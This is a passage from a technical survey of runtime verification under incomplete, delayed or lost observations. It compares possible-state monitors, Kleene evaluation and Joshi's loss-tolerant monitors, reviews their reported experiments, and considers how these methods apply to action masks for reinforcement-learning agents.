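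Checking every completion soon becomes impractical. With eight fluents and a gap of five steps, there are 2⁴⁰ completions, about 1.1 trillion. But many of them leave the monitor in the same state, so the monitor can track the set of states it could be in instead of listing every completion. The party monitor for one guest and one kind of item has only two states, no matter how long the gap is. The difficulty comes from large formulas with many fluents rather than from long traces.

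### Monitors for incomplete records

Wang and colleagues designed their method for traces in which the order of events is unknown. A safety researcher at the US Food and Drug Administration had proposed a "life data recorder" for medical devices, similar to an aircraft's black box. The recorder saves a snapshot at the end of each fixed period, containing the values each variable took but only partial information about their order.

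In one of the paper's examples, x changes from 2 to 3 during a period, while y changes from 4 to 3, then to 2, then back to 4. There are four possible orders, because the change in x could have come before, between or after the changes in y. The formula O(x = y) is true because x and y are equal at some point in all four orders. But the value of "x and y were once both 3" is unknown, because it is true in only two of them.

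For each snapshot, the algorithm evaluates the formula and its parts on every possible order. It stores "true" for a part if all orders give true, "false" if all give false, and "unknown" otherwise. It starts the next snapshot from these values, so it loses any link between two unknown parts.

A mask designer would have to change the method's definitions before using them. The method uses a weak "since", which is also true if φ₁ has held from the start and φ₂ has never occurred. With it, the boat-race formulas would permit every move before the first checkpoint, whereas with the mask's own "since" they permit none. At step 0, the method's "yesterday" takes the current value, while the mask's is false.

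Wang and colleagues tested the algorithm on 40 random traces of 20 snapshots each and 625 formulas generated from 25 common patterns. Of the 25,000 combinations of trace and formula, 15.61% ended with the verdict "unknown". The verdict was unknown at some point in 7,129 combinations, and in about half of these (3,660) it stayed unknown until the end. The experiment did not measure how many of the unknown verdicts a more exact method could have settled. The computation took almost seven hours, and 97.7% of that time was spent checking possible orders, whose number grows exponentially with the number of events in a snapshot.

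Messages can also arrive late or not at all. *Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) presents a monitor for this case. Its formulas refer to later times and can compare data values, such as the customer numbers in two bank transactions. The monitor starts with one interval, from time 0 to infinity, about which it has no information. A message about an event at time 3 splits this interval into the time before 3, the point 3 and the time after. Serial numbers on the messages let the monitor delete intervals in which nothing happened.

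Basin and colleagues use Kleene's tables and prove that new information can change a verdict of "unknown" to true or false, but never reverses a verdict of true or false. A mask could benefit from the same property. If a late message shows that the robot served Ben during the missed step, O *served_food_ana* can change from unknown back to false, and Ana can have her snack. But a mask that stores only the latest truth values cannot use the message. It would also have to keep the values from before the gap and the fluents since then, so that it could repeat the updates from that point. Basin and colleagues' monitor keeps the unresolved parts of its formulas for this purpose.

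They also prove that their monitor reports every verdict that its three-valued evaluation can reach from the messages received so far. This guarantee is weaker than finding every certain truth. For example, the formula "at every time, p holds and p will later fail" is a contradiction, but the monitor reports nothing until a message shows that p is false. They chose the weaker guarantee because a monitor that detected every such case would have to decide whether formulas in its language can be satisfied, and no algorithm can do this for their logic, even without the data values.

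Basin and colleagues measured running time on 60-second artificial logs with about 100 events per second. For the simplest of four banking rules, which requires a report soon after each large transaction, the monitor took about 1 second when messages arrived in order and 3.5 seconds when their delays varied with a standard deviation of 10 seconds. It ran several orders of magnitude faster on versions of the rules without data values, which is encouraging for masks, whose fluents are either true or false. The tests did not include lost messages, although the theory covers them.

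*Runtime Verification For Timed Event Streams With Partial Information* (Leucker, Sánchez and colleagues, 2019) handles gaps in which the number of events is unknown. Its monitors compute output streams from input streams, for example the sum of all values since the last reset. The method requires only the times when information stopped arriving and when it became reliable again. During a gap in the input, the output has a gap too. If a value of 3 arrives after the gap, the monitor can detect that the sum changed but cannot compute it. After the next reset, the sum is exact again, just as the value of "since" becomes known again when its right-hand side becomes true.

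Leucker and colleagues build such a monitor by replacing each basic operation with a version that accepts gaps and unknown values. They prove that the resulting monitor is sound and that each new operation on its own loses as little information as possible. Combining operations can lose more information than necessary, for the same reason that Kleene evaluation can return "unknown" for a formula that must be true.

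Tests on eight specifications compared the new monitors' output with the best possible output, found by working through every way of filling the gaps. This method limited the tests to short traces with a few brief gaps. The output was as accurate as possible for four specifications, including the sum since the last reset. The largest loss of accuracy was for a specification that detects bursts of events. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means no uncertainty about the output, it scored 0.336 when 0.152 was achievable. The chains of dependent operations in the new monitors were 16 to 34 times as long as in the originals, but this factor does not grow with trace length.

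Leucker and colleagues avoid some of these losses by treating a frequent combination of operations as a single operation. One such combination finds the time of the most recent event. After a gap, the separate operations return a completely unknown time, because the second is applied without the information that its input is a time. The combined operation returns an interval from the last observed event to the end of the gap, which is the best possible answer.

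## Tracking every state the monitor could be in

Kleene evaluation can fail to detect that a formula must be true because it stores a separate value for each part of the formula and loses the links between them. A monitor can keep those links by storing its possible-state set, which contains every state it could be in given what it has observed. This method detects every case in which the observations guarantee that the formula is true, and for a fixed formula the computation per step does not grow with the length of the trace.

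### The construction

The construction starts with an ordinary monitor for the formula, which has a finite set Q of states, an initial state q₀ and an update function δ. If the monitor is in state q and reads the complete fluents ℓ, its next state is δ(q, ℓ). A state is accepting if the formula is true whenever the monitor has just entered it. For some formulas, the stored bits do not determine whether the formula is true, so the state needs one extra bit for the formula's current value.

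When observations are missing, the monitor reads an observation o that may leave some fluents open. Let C(o) be the set of complete inputs ℓ that agree with o. It has one member if the monitor observes every fluent, two if one fluent is missing, and 2ⁿ if all n fluents are missing. The algorithm is short:

```
P ← {q₀}
at each step:
    read the observation o
    P ← { δ(q, ℓ) : q in P, ℓ in C(o) }
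    if every state in P is accepting, report "true"
    else if no state in P is accepting, report "false"
    else report "unknown"
```

The monitor for the bus rule, "every time you took the bus, you bought a new ticket beforehand", has two bits. One records whether the passenger has an unused ticket, and the other records whether she has kept the rule so far. In the following trace, the monitor observes nothing at step 1.

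| Step | Observation | Possible states | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | buys a ticket, no ride | ticket, rule kept | true |
| 1 | nothing observed | ticket, rule kept; or no ticket, rule kept | true |
| 2 | rides, buys nothing | no ticket, rule kept; or no ticket, rule broken | unknown |
| 3 | rides, buys nothing | no ticket, rule broken | false |

The verdict at step 1 is true because the ticket from step 0 covers any ride she may have taken. At step 2, the verdict depends on whether she used that ticket during the gap. She certainly has no ticket after the ride at step 2, so the ride at step 3 breaks the rule in every completion.

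Kleene evaluation gives the same verdicts on this trace. The two methods differ when unknown values depend on each other. Suppose neither Ana nor Ben has had a snack, and at step 3 the monitor registers that the robot served one of them but cannot tell which, because of their matching costumes. The robot may return to its dock once it has served at least one of the two:

O *served_food_ana* ∨ O *served_food_ben*

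A monitor with one bit per guest has four states. After step 3, its set of possible states contains "only Ana served" and "only Ben served". Both are accepting, so the verdict is true, whereas Kleene evaluation returns unknown. Separate monitors for each guest would also lose the information that one of the two was served, so the whole formula needs a single monitor.

If the monitor misses a step entirely, it still cannot determine whether Ana has had her snack, because no method can resolve what the observations leave open.

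### Why the result is exact, and what it costs

After every step, P contains exactly the states that the monitor reaches on some completion of the trace so far. This is true at the start, when P contains only q₀. If it is true after some step, each completion up to the next step is an earlier completion followed by one input from C(o). The monitor is deterministic, so it ends in δ(q, ℓ) for some q in P and some ℓ in C(o), and the algorithm adds that state. Conversely, every state the algorithm adds comes from such a completion. All states in P are therefore accepting exactly when the formula is true in every completion, which is the definition of certain truth.

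The proof assumes that what could have happened at one step does not depend on what happened at another. Suppose a log shows that the robot handed over exactly one snack during a two-step gap, but not when or to whom. If the algorithm treats the two steps separately, it includes completions in which Ana received a snack at the first step and Ben at the second, so P is too large. The definite verdicts are still correct, but the algorithm returns "unknown" in some cases where the log settles the answer.

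One step takes at most |P| × |C(o)| evaluations of δ, which can reach |Q| × 2ⁿ when all n fluents are missing. For an observation that recurs, such as a blank camera image, the algorithm can compute the successors of each state in advance. The step then combines at most |Q| stored sets, which takes at most |Q|² operations. If the length of a gap is unknown, the algorithm can keep adding successors until P stops growing, which happens after at most |Q| rounds.

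A program can also build the complete table in advance and treat each possible-state set as one state of a new deterministic monitor. Each step is then a single look-up, but there can be up to 2^|Q| − 1 non-empty sets. The bus monitor has four states, so it has at most 15 such sets. The party monitor for four guests has 256 states, so it could have about 10⁷⁷. Storing only the current set avoids this table and needs 256 marks, one for each state. The number of marks can still grow exponentially with the length of the formula, as expected for a coNP-complete problem.

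The growth of the set of possible states is a practical concern in systems with many participants. *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions* (2026) describes a monitor that checks messages between several agents against a protocol. In one example, the monitor misses the first message, which could have been either of two, and has to track both possibilities. If it then observes a message that the protocol allows after only one of them, it returns to a single state. Ruling out the other possibility assumes that the agents follow the protocol, since the other message could have come first and the observed one could be a violation. To limit the number of states, the paper suggests using several monitors that each observe part of the system and share what they see.

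The same calculation can also be useful before a system runs. *ETAS* (2026) presents a programming language for agent systems. The language's compiler computes the monitor states that a program's possible traces could reach. If some of these states are accepting and others are not, the compiler keeps a monitor for use at run time.

### Modelling what was lost

*Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams* (Kushwaha, Purandare and Dwyer, 2020) gives a general form of the construction for checking running programs. Events may be missing because a network lost them or because a developer chose to skip them, since checking each one slows the program down.

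They describe a type of loss by a relation R between sequences of original events and the single symbols that the monitor reads in their place. The symbol "2", for instance, could stand for any two events. When the monitor reads a symbol γ, it applies every sequence that γ could stand for:

P ← { δ(q, x) : q in P, x in R⁻¹(γ) }

where δ(q, x) is the state that the monitor reaches from q after the whole sequence x. Because γ can cover several steps, this form can also handle the log with exactly one handover during a gap. Its symbol stands for the sequences with one handover and no others.

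Their main example is a rule for programs that go through the items in a collection one by one. After creating an iterator (c), the program may request the next item (n), but not after updating the collection (u). Suppose the monitor reads c, 2, u, n, where the 2 means that two events were lost. Each lost event could be u or n, so there are four possible completions. After the 2, the monitor could be in any of three states: no update since the iterator was created, an update but no request after it, or the error state. The u and n that follow lead from each of these states to the error state, so the program certainly broke the rule.

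Several other kinds of loss fit the same definition:

- The monitor receives the number of lost events of each type, but not their order.
- It receives an event but not the object the event belongs to, as with two guests in matching costumes.
- It receives one symbol in place of all the events in a program loop.
- It receives no sign of the loss, but the designer knows which types of event can disappear.

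Because events in the last case can be lost silently, the monitor must allow for missing events before every event it reads. This is safe but can make a rule useless. If any message about a served snack could disappear silently, Ana's monitor could be in "served" from the first possible handover onwards, and it could then never establish that she is still entitled to a snack.

Kushwaha and colleagues call a monitor complete if it raises no false alarms, and sound if it misses no violations. This differs from the use of "sound" for Kleene evaluation, where it meant that every definite verdict is correct. When events are lost, a monitor usually can't be both sound and complete in Kushwaha and colleagues' sense. The possible-state monitor is complete if it reports a violation only when its set contains nothing but the error state.

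It is also "optimally sound among all complete monitors", meaning it detects every violation that any complete monitor could detect from the same observations. If it reports no violation, at least one completion obeys the rule, so a monitor that reported a violation would raise a false alarm on that completion.

The opposite design reports a violation as soon as the error state enters the set. It misses no violations and raises as few false alarms as such a monitor can. Both designs track the same set of possible states and differ only in when they report a violation.

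The complete monitor can merge two sets of possible states that differ only in whether they include the error state, as long as both contain some other state. A program cannot leave the error state, so for any later events the monitor will report a violation from both sets or from neither. Merging reduces the bound from 2^|Q| to 2^(|Q|−1) states. A mask can't merge these sets because it has to distinguish "certainly no violation" from "possibly a violation".

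### Measured precision and smaller monitors

Kushwaha and colleagues tested the complete monitor in a simulation with 26 rules about the correct use of Java classes. They generated 1,000 random traces for each rule and each length from 3 to 25 events. At each point, monitoring switched off with 10% or 30% probability, for an average of about three or six events. The monitor received the number of missing events but not their types.

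| | Lightest loss (10%, average 3 events) | Heaviest loss (30%, average 6 events) |
|---|---|---|
| Violations detected, by rule | 60% to 95% | 15% to 71% |
| Average share of events processed | 84.9% | 54.2% |

The detection rates are for traces of 5 to 10 events. They were generally higher for longer traces, which give a violation more chances to show up in the visible events. Under the heaviest loss, the lowest rate for any rule was 15%, and that rule's rate rose to 21% for traces of 15 to 20 events. As the theory guarantees, the monitor raised no false alarms.

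The study did not report running times, so the share of events processed is the only measure of overhead. The 26 monitors had at most five states each, so none of the new monitors needed more than 16 states. The random traces contained far more violations than real programs would produce. Kushwaha and colleagues excluded rules for which this kind of loss makes the problem trivial, such as "this event happens at most once". The party rule has this form.

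For larger rules, they propose a monitor that keeps only some of the possible-state sets. When the monitor would enter a set that the designer has removed, it instead enters a larger set containing it. This never causes a false alarm, because the true state always remains in the set, but the monitor may miss violations that the exact one would detect. In their example, a monitor reduced from eight states to six no longer detects the violation in the string bcb. They do not give an algorithm for choosing which sets to keep and did not test the smaller monitors.

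Kleene evaluation makes a similar approximation. When it marks Ana's and Ben's bits as unknown, it replaces "only Ana served, or only Ben served" with all four combinations of the two bits. With k stored bits, it needs at most 3ᵏ combinations of true, false and unknown, which is 6,561 for the party monitor's eight bits instead of about 10⁷⁷.

### When the monitor is not told of the loss

An ordinary monitor, which treats its input as complete, can still give some reliable verdicts when that input has been altered in transit. Kauffman, Havelund and Fischmeister (2021) study which verdicts remain reliable in *What can we monitor over unreliable channels?* In their setting, the designer knows what kinds of alteration are possible, but the monitor gets no indication of where they occurred. One of their examples is the Mars Science Laboratory rover, whose data arrive out of order, with some low-priority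 messages reaching Earth days late.

A mutation is a change to a trace. The four basic types are loss of a step, corruption of a step into a different one, repetition of a step, and a swap of two neighbouring steps. A formula is immune to a mutation if the monitor always gives the same verdict on the original and the changed trace. A formula that is immune to a single mutation of a given type is also immune to any number of them, because each one leaves the verdict unchanged.

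Kauffman and colleagues' algorithm tests whether a formula is immune to a mutation. From every reachable monitor state, it follows a short original sequence and its mutated version, and marks the two resulting states as equivalent. It then follows the same further inputs from both and merges any groups of states that have to be equivalent. If a group contains both an accepting and a non-accepting state, the formula is not immune. For example, when the party monitor is in "not yet", the original event moves it to "served", but if the event is lost, it stays in "not yet". Only one of these states permits a snack, so the rule is not immune to loss. For a fixed set of input symbols and simple mutations, the running time is almost linear in the number of monitor states. Designers can also define their own mutations, such as one in which only low-priority messages can disappear.

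A formula that is not immune may still have a trustworthy verdict. A verdict is trustworthy if, whenever the monitor reports it on the changed trace, it would have reported the same verdict on the original. For example, "a happens eventually" becomes true once the monitor reads an a. Losing events can't create an a, so "true" is trustworthy under loss. If the monitor has read no a, its verdict is "unknown", which is not trustworthy because the lost events may have included an a.

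The two verdicts differ because loss only removes steps. The original trace contains the received steps and any lost ones, so a verdict is trustworthy if adding steps can't overturn it. Kauffman and colleagues prove that "true" is trustworthy under loss if inserting steps into a trace that satisfies the formula never makes it violate the formula. They also claim the converse, but the formula "b happens eventually, or a holds at every step" is a counterexample. The monitor reports "true" only after it has read a b, and added steps can't remove that b, so "true" is trustworthy. Yet inserting a step with neither a nor b into an endless run of a's turns a satisfying trace into a violating one.

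Their formulas refer to the future, but the definitions also work for past formulas, which are always either true or false on a complete trace. The table lists which verdicts are trustworthy for four conditions that a mask might use.

| Condition | Lost step | Repeated step | Swapped steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| O p: p has happened | only "true" | both | both |
| H ¬p: p has never happened | only "false" | both | both |
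| ¬r S m: no r since the last m | neither | both | neither |
| *close* ∧ Y *close* ∧ YY *close*: closed for three steps | neither | only "false" | neither |

For ¬r S m, a lost r can make the formula wrongly true, and a lost m can make it wrongly false. For the valve condition, a repeated reading can make two closed steps look like three, so a mask could let the valve open too early. The table omits corruption because no verdict on any of these conditions can be trusted when readings may be corrupted.

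Kauffman and colleagues classified the rules in an earlier collection. Of the rules that applied to an entire run, 37.2% concerned whether, or how often, a condition holds. They found that repeating or reordering events does not change the verdicts on these rules, and that when events are lost, one of the possible verdicts can still be trusted.

When messages can be lost, the reliability of a mask's permissions depends on which verdict grants them. The party mask permits a snack for Ana when *served_food_ana* has never been true. This condition has the form H ¬p, for which a "true" verdict isn't trustworthy under loss, so the mask's refusals are reliable but its permissions are not. A rule that permits alcohol only after a guest has shown proof of age has the form O p. Under this rule, a lost message can cause an unnecessary refusal, but it can't make the mask permit a forbidden drink.

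## Monitors that recover after lost events

For some formulas, a monitor that misses an event can recover once it reads the right later event. Joshi and colleagues (2017) present an algorithm that identifies these formulas and builds monitors for them. When an event goes missing, these monitors move to an extra state, "?", and leave it once a later event determines which state they should be in. The monitors of Kushwaha and colleagues instead track every state they could be in. Varricchione and colleagues cite the 2017 paper for masks with missing fluents.

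Joshi (2015) had already set out the method in *RitHM*, a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, with definitions, pseudocode, proofs and experiments. The abstract of the 2017 paper lists the same algorithm, the same notion of "monotonicity" and tests on the same kinds of data. Taleb and colleagues' description of the 2017 paper in their survey agrees with the thesis on the main definitions, the running time and the size of the monitors.

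### Transient loss

In Joshi's model, an observer extracts events from a running program and passes them to a monitor. An event is the set of propositions that are true at one step, like the set of fluents τᵢ in a trace. The link between the program and the observer can lose events, and the observer then sends the symbol χ in place of each lost event. Everything the observer sends reaches the monitor.

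The loss must be transient. The trace a₁a₂…aₙ contains finitely many bounded intervals [i₁, j₁], …, [iₘ, jₘ] in which every event is χ, and the observer receives further events after each interval. This definition covers a camera that restarts after a fault but not one that breaks permanently.

The symbol χ always stands for a whole step. Taleb and colleagues point out that the method covers only the complete loss of an event and cannot represent one that is partly known. If a camera shows the snack in the robot's gripper but not the guest's face, the observer has to send χ and discard the information about the snack.

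### Verdicts on an unfinished run

Joshi's formulas use the future operators of linear temporal logic (LTL). The formula □φ means that φ holds now and at every later step, and ◇φ means that φ holds now or at some later step. LTL describes infinite runs, but a monitor has read only a finite beginning of the run, so it often cannot decide whether the whole run satisfies the formula.

The simplest treatment has three verdicts. "True" means that every infinite continuation of the trace satisfies the formula, "false" means that none does, and "unknown" covers everything else. With these verdicts, a monitor for □(a → ◇b), "every a is eventually followed by b", is useless because it returns "unknown" after every finite trace. Any finite trace can continue so that every a is eventually followed by b, or so that some later a never is.

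RV-LTL, a version of the logic that Bauer and colleagues developed for runtime verification, divides "unknown" into two verdicts:

| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| True | Every continuation satisfies the formula. |
| Presumably true | Continuations differ, but the formula would hold if the run ended now. |
| Presumably false | Continuations differ, and the formula would fail if the run ended now. |
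| False | Every continuation violates the formula. |

RV-LTL evaluates a run as if it ended now. It counts "eventually φ" as failed if φ has not yet happened, and "always φ" as kept if nothing has broken it. The verdicts "true" and "false" are final, but "presumably true" and "presumably false" can change with each event.

The RV-LTL verdicts "presumably true" and "presumably false" describe only the trace so far and do not forecast how it will continue. For example, the formulas "p holds infinitely often" and "p holds at every step from some point on" have different meanings, yet they get the same verdict after every finite trace. Both are "presumably true" if p holds at the last step and "presumably false" if it does not.

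Joshi adds a fifth verdict, "?", which means that the monitor's state is no longer known. The two "presumably" verdicts, by contrast, mean that the state is known but the outcome still depends on later events.

### "Every a is eventually followed by b"

The RV-LTL monitor for □(a → ◇b) has two states. In q₀, no a is waiting for a b, and the verdict is "presumably true". In q₁, an a is waiting, and the verdict is "presumably false". An event can contain a, b, both or neither:

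| State | a only | b only | a and b | neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q₀ | q₁ | q₀ | q₀ | q₀ |
| q₁ | q₁ | q₀ | q₀ | q₁ |

An event with both a and b leads to q₀ because "eventually" includes the present step.

The two rows agree in the first three columns, so the monitor's next state does not depend on its current state in those cases. An event with neither a nor b leaves the state unchanged, so observing one after a gap does not help determine which state the monitor should be in.

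The loss-tolerant monitor adds a third state, q₂, with the verdict "?". From any state, χ leads to q₂. From q₂, an event with only a leads to q₁, an event with b leads to q₀, and an event with neither proposition leaves the monitor in q₂.

The following trace has a gap at steps 1 and 2. The last two rows show an ordinary monitor's verdicts on two of the possible full traces.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
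|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event read | a | χ | χ | neither | b | neither | a |
| Loss-tolerant monitor | presumably false | ? | ? | ? | presumably true | presumably true | presumably false |
| Full trace with b at step 1 only | presumably false | presumably true | presumably true | presumably true | presumably true | presumably true | presumably false |
| Full trace with neither in the gap | presumably false | presumably false | presumably false | presumably false | presumably true | presumably true | presumably false |

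The verdicts for the two full traces differ at steps 1 to 3, so "?" is the only correct answer there. From step 4 onwards the verdicts match, and the loss-tolerant monitor outputs the same ones.

Taleb and colleagues say the number of lost events is known, but the monitor does not use it. Because χ leads from q₂ back to q₂, a gap of one event has the same effect as a gap of a thousand. In one experiment, Joshi compressed each run of χ symbols into a single χ.

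### Loss-tolerant clusters and alphabets

The example works because the monitor has two properties, which Joshi defines for monitors in general. As before, δ(q, α) is the state the monitor moves to from q when it reads α.

A loss-tolerant cluster is a non-empty set Qₛ of states that no event leads out of, meaning that δ(q, α) is in Qₛ for every q in Qₛ and every observed event α. The set cannot contain a final state, which is one with the verdict "true" or "false".

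The cluster's loss-tolerant alphabet Σ⁻ is a non-empty set of events, each of which takes every state in the cluster to the same successor. If α is in Σ⁻, then δ(q, α) = δ(q′, α) for all q and q′ in Qₛ.

In the example, the cluster is {q₀, q₁}, and the alphabet contains the three events that include a or b.

Correctness follows from these definitions. Suppose the monitor is in a state of the cluster when a gap begins. No event leads out of the cluster, so the correct state is still in the cluster after the gap, whichever events were lost. The correct state also remains in the cluster while the monitor reads events outside the alphabet. The first event from the alphabet sends every state of the cluster to the same successor, so the monitor can move to that successor with certainty. It then gives the same verdicts as a monitor that has read the full trace.

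Recovery can depend on when the gap begins. Joshi's example is p → □◇(q U r), where "q U r" means that q holds until r does. The formula is equivalent to "if p holds at the first step, then r holds infinitely often". Its monitor moves from the start state to the final state "true" if p is false at the first step. Otherwise it moves between two states that record whether r held at the latest event. These two states form a cluster, and every observed event belongs to the cluster's alphabet, so the monitor recovers at the first event after a gap. But if the gap includes the first step, whether p held then cannot be determined from later events, and the verdict remains "?" for the rest of the run.

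### The limit for safety formulas

A finite trace can permanently violate a safety formula, which describes something that must never happen, or permanently satisfy a guarantee formula, which describes something that must happen at least once. Joshi writes that a monitor cannot in general handle either kind soundly when events are lost unless those events are recovered. A lost event may have been the violation of a safety formula, or the event that a guarantee formula requires, such as the exit in "the thread eventually exits".

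The same limit follows from the definition of a cluster. If the monitor for a safety formula is in a state whose verdict is not yet final, some continuation violates the formula within finitely many events. The monitor can therefore reach the final state "false" from there. Any set of states that includes the current one and that no event leads out of must also include "false", which the definition forbids, so a safety formula has no loss-tolerant cluster. The same argument applies to guarantee formulas and the final state "true".

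"Never serve Ana twice" and "keep the valve closed for three seconds after closing it" are both safety formulas. Taleb and colleagues give □(*a* → (*b* ∧ *c*)) as a pattern that the method cannot monitor soundly. It is also a safety formula, because a single step where *a* is true and either *b* or *c* is false violates it.

Adding a deadline can turn a formula that tolerates loss into one that does not. "Every request is eventually followed by a response" has a cluster, because no finite trace can violate it. If the response must come within three steps, the formula no longer has a cluster, because a deadline may have passed during the gap and a later response would not show whether it was met.

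The one exception is when the formula already has a final verdict before the gap begins. Lost events cannot change that verdict, as Joshi notes for a violation of "p always holds".

The method also misses some verdicts it could reach on safety formulas. Suppose a monitor for "p always holds" misses one event and then reads an event in which p is false. The run has violated the formula, whatever happened in the gap. But in Joshi's pseudocode, the monitor enters a "?" state that it never leaves, because the formula has no cluster. A monitor that tracks its possible states would report the violation.

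### Building the monitor

Joshi's algorithm runs before monitoring starts:

1. Translate the formula into an RV-LTL monitor with n states, using the construction of Bauer and colleagues. If it has only one state, report that the formula is not monitorable under loss.
2. For each set of two or more states, check whether it is a cluster and compute its alphabet.
3. Sort the clusters by size, the smallest first. For each one, create a "?" state and direct χ to it from every state of the cluster that has no transition for χ yet. Let events from the alphabet lead out of "?" to the common successor, and let all other events lead back to "?".
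4. Create one more "?" state, which no event leads out of, and direct χ to it from all non-final states that belong to no cluster.

The sorting matters when one cluster lies inside another, because a state in both gets the "?" state of the smaller one. Fewer states are easier to bring together, so the smaller cluster has at least as many events in its alphabet, and the monitor can recover sooner.

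There are about 2ⁿ sets to check, or about a million for a monitor with 20 states. Each check covers every combination of state and event. With m possible events, Joshi gives the worst-case time as proportional to m × n × 2ⁿ. The designer runs these checks once, in advance, and the monitor still needs one look-up per event at run time. Joshi also states that the algorithm adds at most n new states.

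The exponential search is avoidable because a cluster that contains a state q must also contain every state that the monitor can reach from q. If any cluster contains q, the set of these reachable states is therefore the smallest such cluster, and it has the largest alphabet. Checking one set for each state, n in total, is enough. The translation in the first step still takes time exponential in the length of the formula.

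### Recovery that takes more than one event

Joshi states that a trace can be monitored through a loss if and only if the monitor is in a cluster when the gap begins and later reads an event from that cluster's alphabet. His proof shows that these conditions are sufficient. They are also necessary for the monitors his algorithm builds, but other monitors can recover without them.

The monitor for the formula "every a is eventually followed by b, and every c is eventually followed by d" has four states, because it tracks whether an a still needs a b and whether a c still needs a d. All four states form one cluster. An event leads from all of them to the same state only if it contains a or b, and also c or d.

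Suppose the program emits one proposition at a time, and the monitor reads b and then d after a gap. After the b, no a is waiting. After the d, no c is waiting either, so the state is certain. But neither event belongs to the alphabet. The loss-tolerant monitor returns to "?" after the b, which erases the information that b has occurred. It does the same after the d, and it never recovers with this program.

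A monitor that tracks its possible states narrows them from four to two after the b and to one after the d. A designer who prefers Joshi's method can build a separate monitor for each half of the formula, since each half recovers on its own.

### Monotonicity

Joshi defines a monitor as monotonic if recovering lost events cannot invalidate a verdict it gave without them. Basin and colleagues prove that their monitor for delayed messages has the same property. In the trace above, the verdict at step 4 is "presumably true", and it stands even if a late message shows that b also occurred at step 1.

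Joshi proves that his monitors are monotonic, using the fact that every verdict other than "?" equals the verdict on the full trace. He contrasts them with methods that estimate the probability that a run satisfies a formula. A recovered event can change such an estimate, for instance by showing that an unlikely violation occurred.

The definition concerns only past events, so the monitor is still monotonic even though a new *a* at step 6 changes its verdict from "presumably true" to "presumably false". Taleb and colleagues word it more broadly: a verdict must not change as new events become available. They infer that the method meets this standard because RV-LTL's own verdicts are monotonic. Under their wording that premise is false, since an ordinary RV-LTL monitor also changes its verdict at step 6.

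Monotonicity does not depend on how often a monitor reaches a verdict, so a monitor that always reports "?" would be monotonic too. The survey rates the method as sound and monotonic but not complete, because the method reports "?" when it reads χ.

### Tests on common formulas

Joshi applied the algorithm to 97 LTL formulas from two collections of commonly used patterns and found 42 monitorable under transient loss. A formula counts as monitorable here if at least one cluster exists, so monitors for some of the 42 may recover only if a gap begins at the right time.

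The loss-tolerant monitors had at most two more states than the originals. They also had 5 to 534 more transitions, depending on the number of states and possible events. Taleb and colleagues report the same figures for the 2017 paper. Memory is therefore a minor concern for formulas of this size. The greater restriction is that 55 of the 97 formulas have no loss-tolerant monitor.

### MPlayer

In the second test, Joshi monitored the video player MPlayer while it played a film. To limit the slowdown from recording function calls, Joshi used DIME, a recording tool with a time budget for each second. Once DIME has used up the budget, it stops recording until the next second begins. Joshi extended it to output χ while recording is off. For comparison, the tool Pin recorded every relevant call.

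He varied the budget from 10% to 100% of each second in steps of 10 percentage points and ran each setting five times. One of the two rules was that whenever MPlayer plays a file, every buffer action is eventually followed by a decode action.

| Recording | Events lost | Effect on the video |
|---|---|---|
| DIME, 10% budget | 96% | smooth enough for Joshi to recommend this setting |
| DIME, 80% budget | about 60% | about 1,000 dropped frames |
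| DIME, 100% budget | about 47% | more dropped frames than at 80% |
| Pin, complete trace | none | up to 3,000 dropped frames |

In the part of the trace that Joshi plots for the 10% budget, the loss-tolerant monitor's verdicts match the ordinary monitor's except where the loss-tolerant monitor reports "?". Both monitors ended with "presumably true" for both rules.

A correct verdict after losing 96% of the events is less impressive than it sounds, because these rules are easy to check. One decode action near the end of the film shows that every earlier buffer action was eventually followed by a decode action, so the monitor can miss almost everything before that. Joshi does not report for what share of the run the verdict was "?", which would matter to anyone who needs an answer while the film is playing.

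The buffer rule is also printed incorrectly, as □*play* → □(*buffer* → ◇*decode*). This formula becomes permanently true at the first step without *play*. Such a step leads from every undecided state to a final state, so the formula has no cluster and fails Joshi's test. His explanation in words fits □(*play* → □(*buffer* → ◇*decode*)), which passes the test.

### Google cluster traces

For the third test, Joshi used roughly a month of public records, starting in May 2011, from a Google computing cluster with about 12,500 machines. The records show when each task was submitted, scheduled, evicted, killed or finished, but some entries are missing. He selected 16,467 tasks with missing or incomplete information, with 7,170,572 events in total, and checked five rules.

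| Rule | Tasks monitored | Tasks skipped | Presumably true | Presumably false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a failure, kill or eviction, every submission is eventually followed by a finish. | 10,847 | 5,620 | 3,572 | 7,275 |
| Every eviction is eventually followed by a new submission. | 10,892 | 5,575 | 10,891 | 1 |
| Every scheduling is eventually followed by a finish, failure, kill or eviction. | 10,892 | 5,575 | 6,240 | 4,652 |
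| Every update of a pending task is eventually followed by its scheduling. | 16,467 | 0 | 16,461 | 6 |
| Every submission is eventually followed by a finish. | 10,892 | 5,575 | 2,876 | 8,016 |

Joshi skipped tasks whose traces did not meet the conditions for recovery, which excluded about a third of the tasks for four of the five rules. This roughly indicates how often the conditions fail on real data, even for rules that have a cluster.

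For the last rule, 74% of the monitored tasks ended with "presumably false", and Joshi concludes that many tasks with incomplete traces do not finish successfully. The verdict means only that the record contains no finish after the last submission. The task may have been killed or may still have been running when the record ended. Unlike in the MPlayer test, the verdicts could not be checked against full traces, because Joshi had no complete record of these tasks.

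## What an action mask should do when it does not know

Varricchione and colleagues suggested that masks with partly observed fluents could build on methods for incomplete traces, but no published follow-up appears to have done this. Utrecht University's *Reinforcement Learning with Declarative Specifications*, the reading list for a course that two of them teach, includes their 2024 paper but, as of July 2026, no successor on missing observations. The student thesis *Pure Past Action Masking for Safe Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* addresses a different problem, extending the method to several agents. Any further work is most likely to be in Varricchione's doctoral dissertation, which Utrecht University's *PhD defence* announces. Except where a source is named, the arguments below are therefore new derivations from the published definitions of masks and monitors, and no experiment has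 tested them.

### Why a mask can recover when a verifier cannot

Combining loss-tolerant monitors with action masks seems to fail from the start, because these monitors recover from a gap only if their formula has a loss-tolerant cluster. No safety formula has one, and the rules that masks enforce, such as "never serve Ana twice", are safety formulas.

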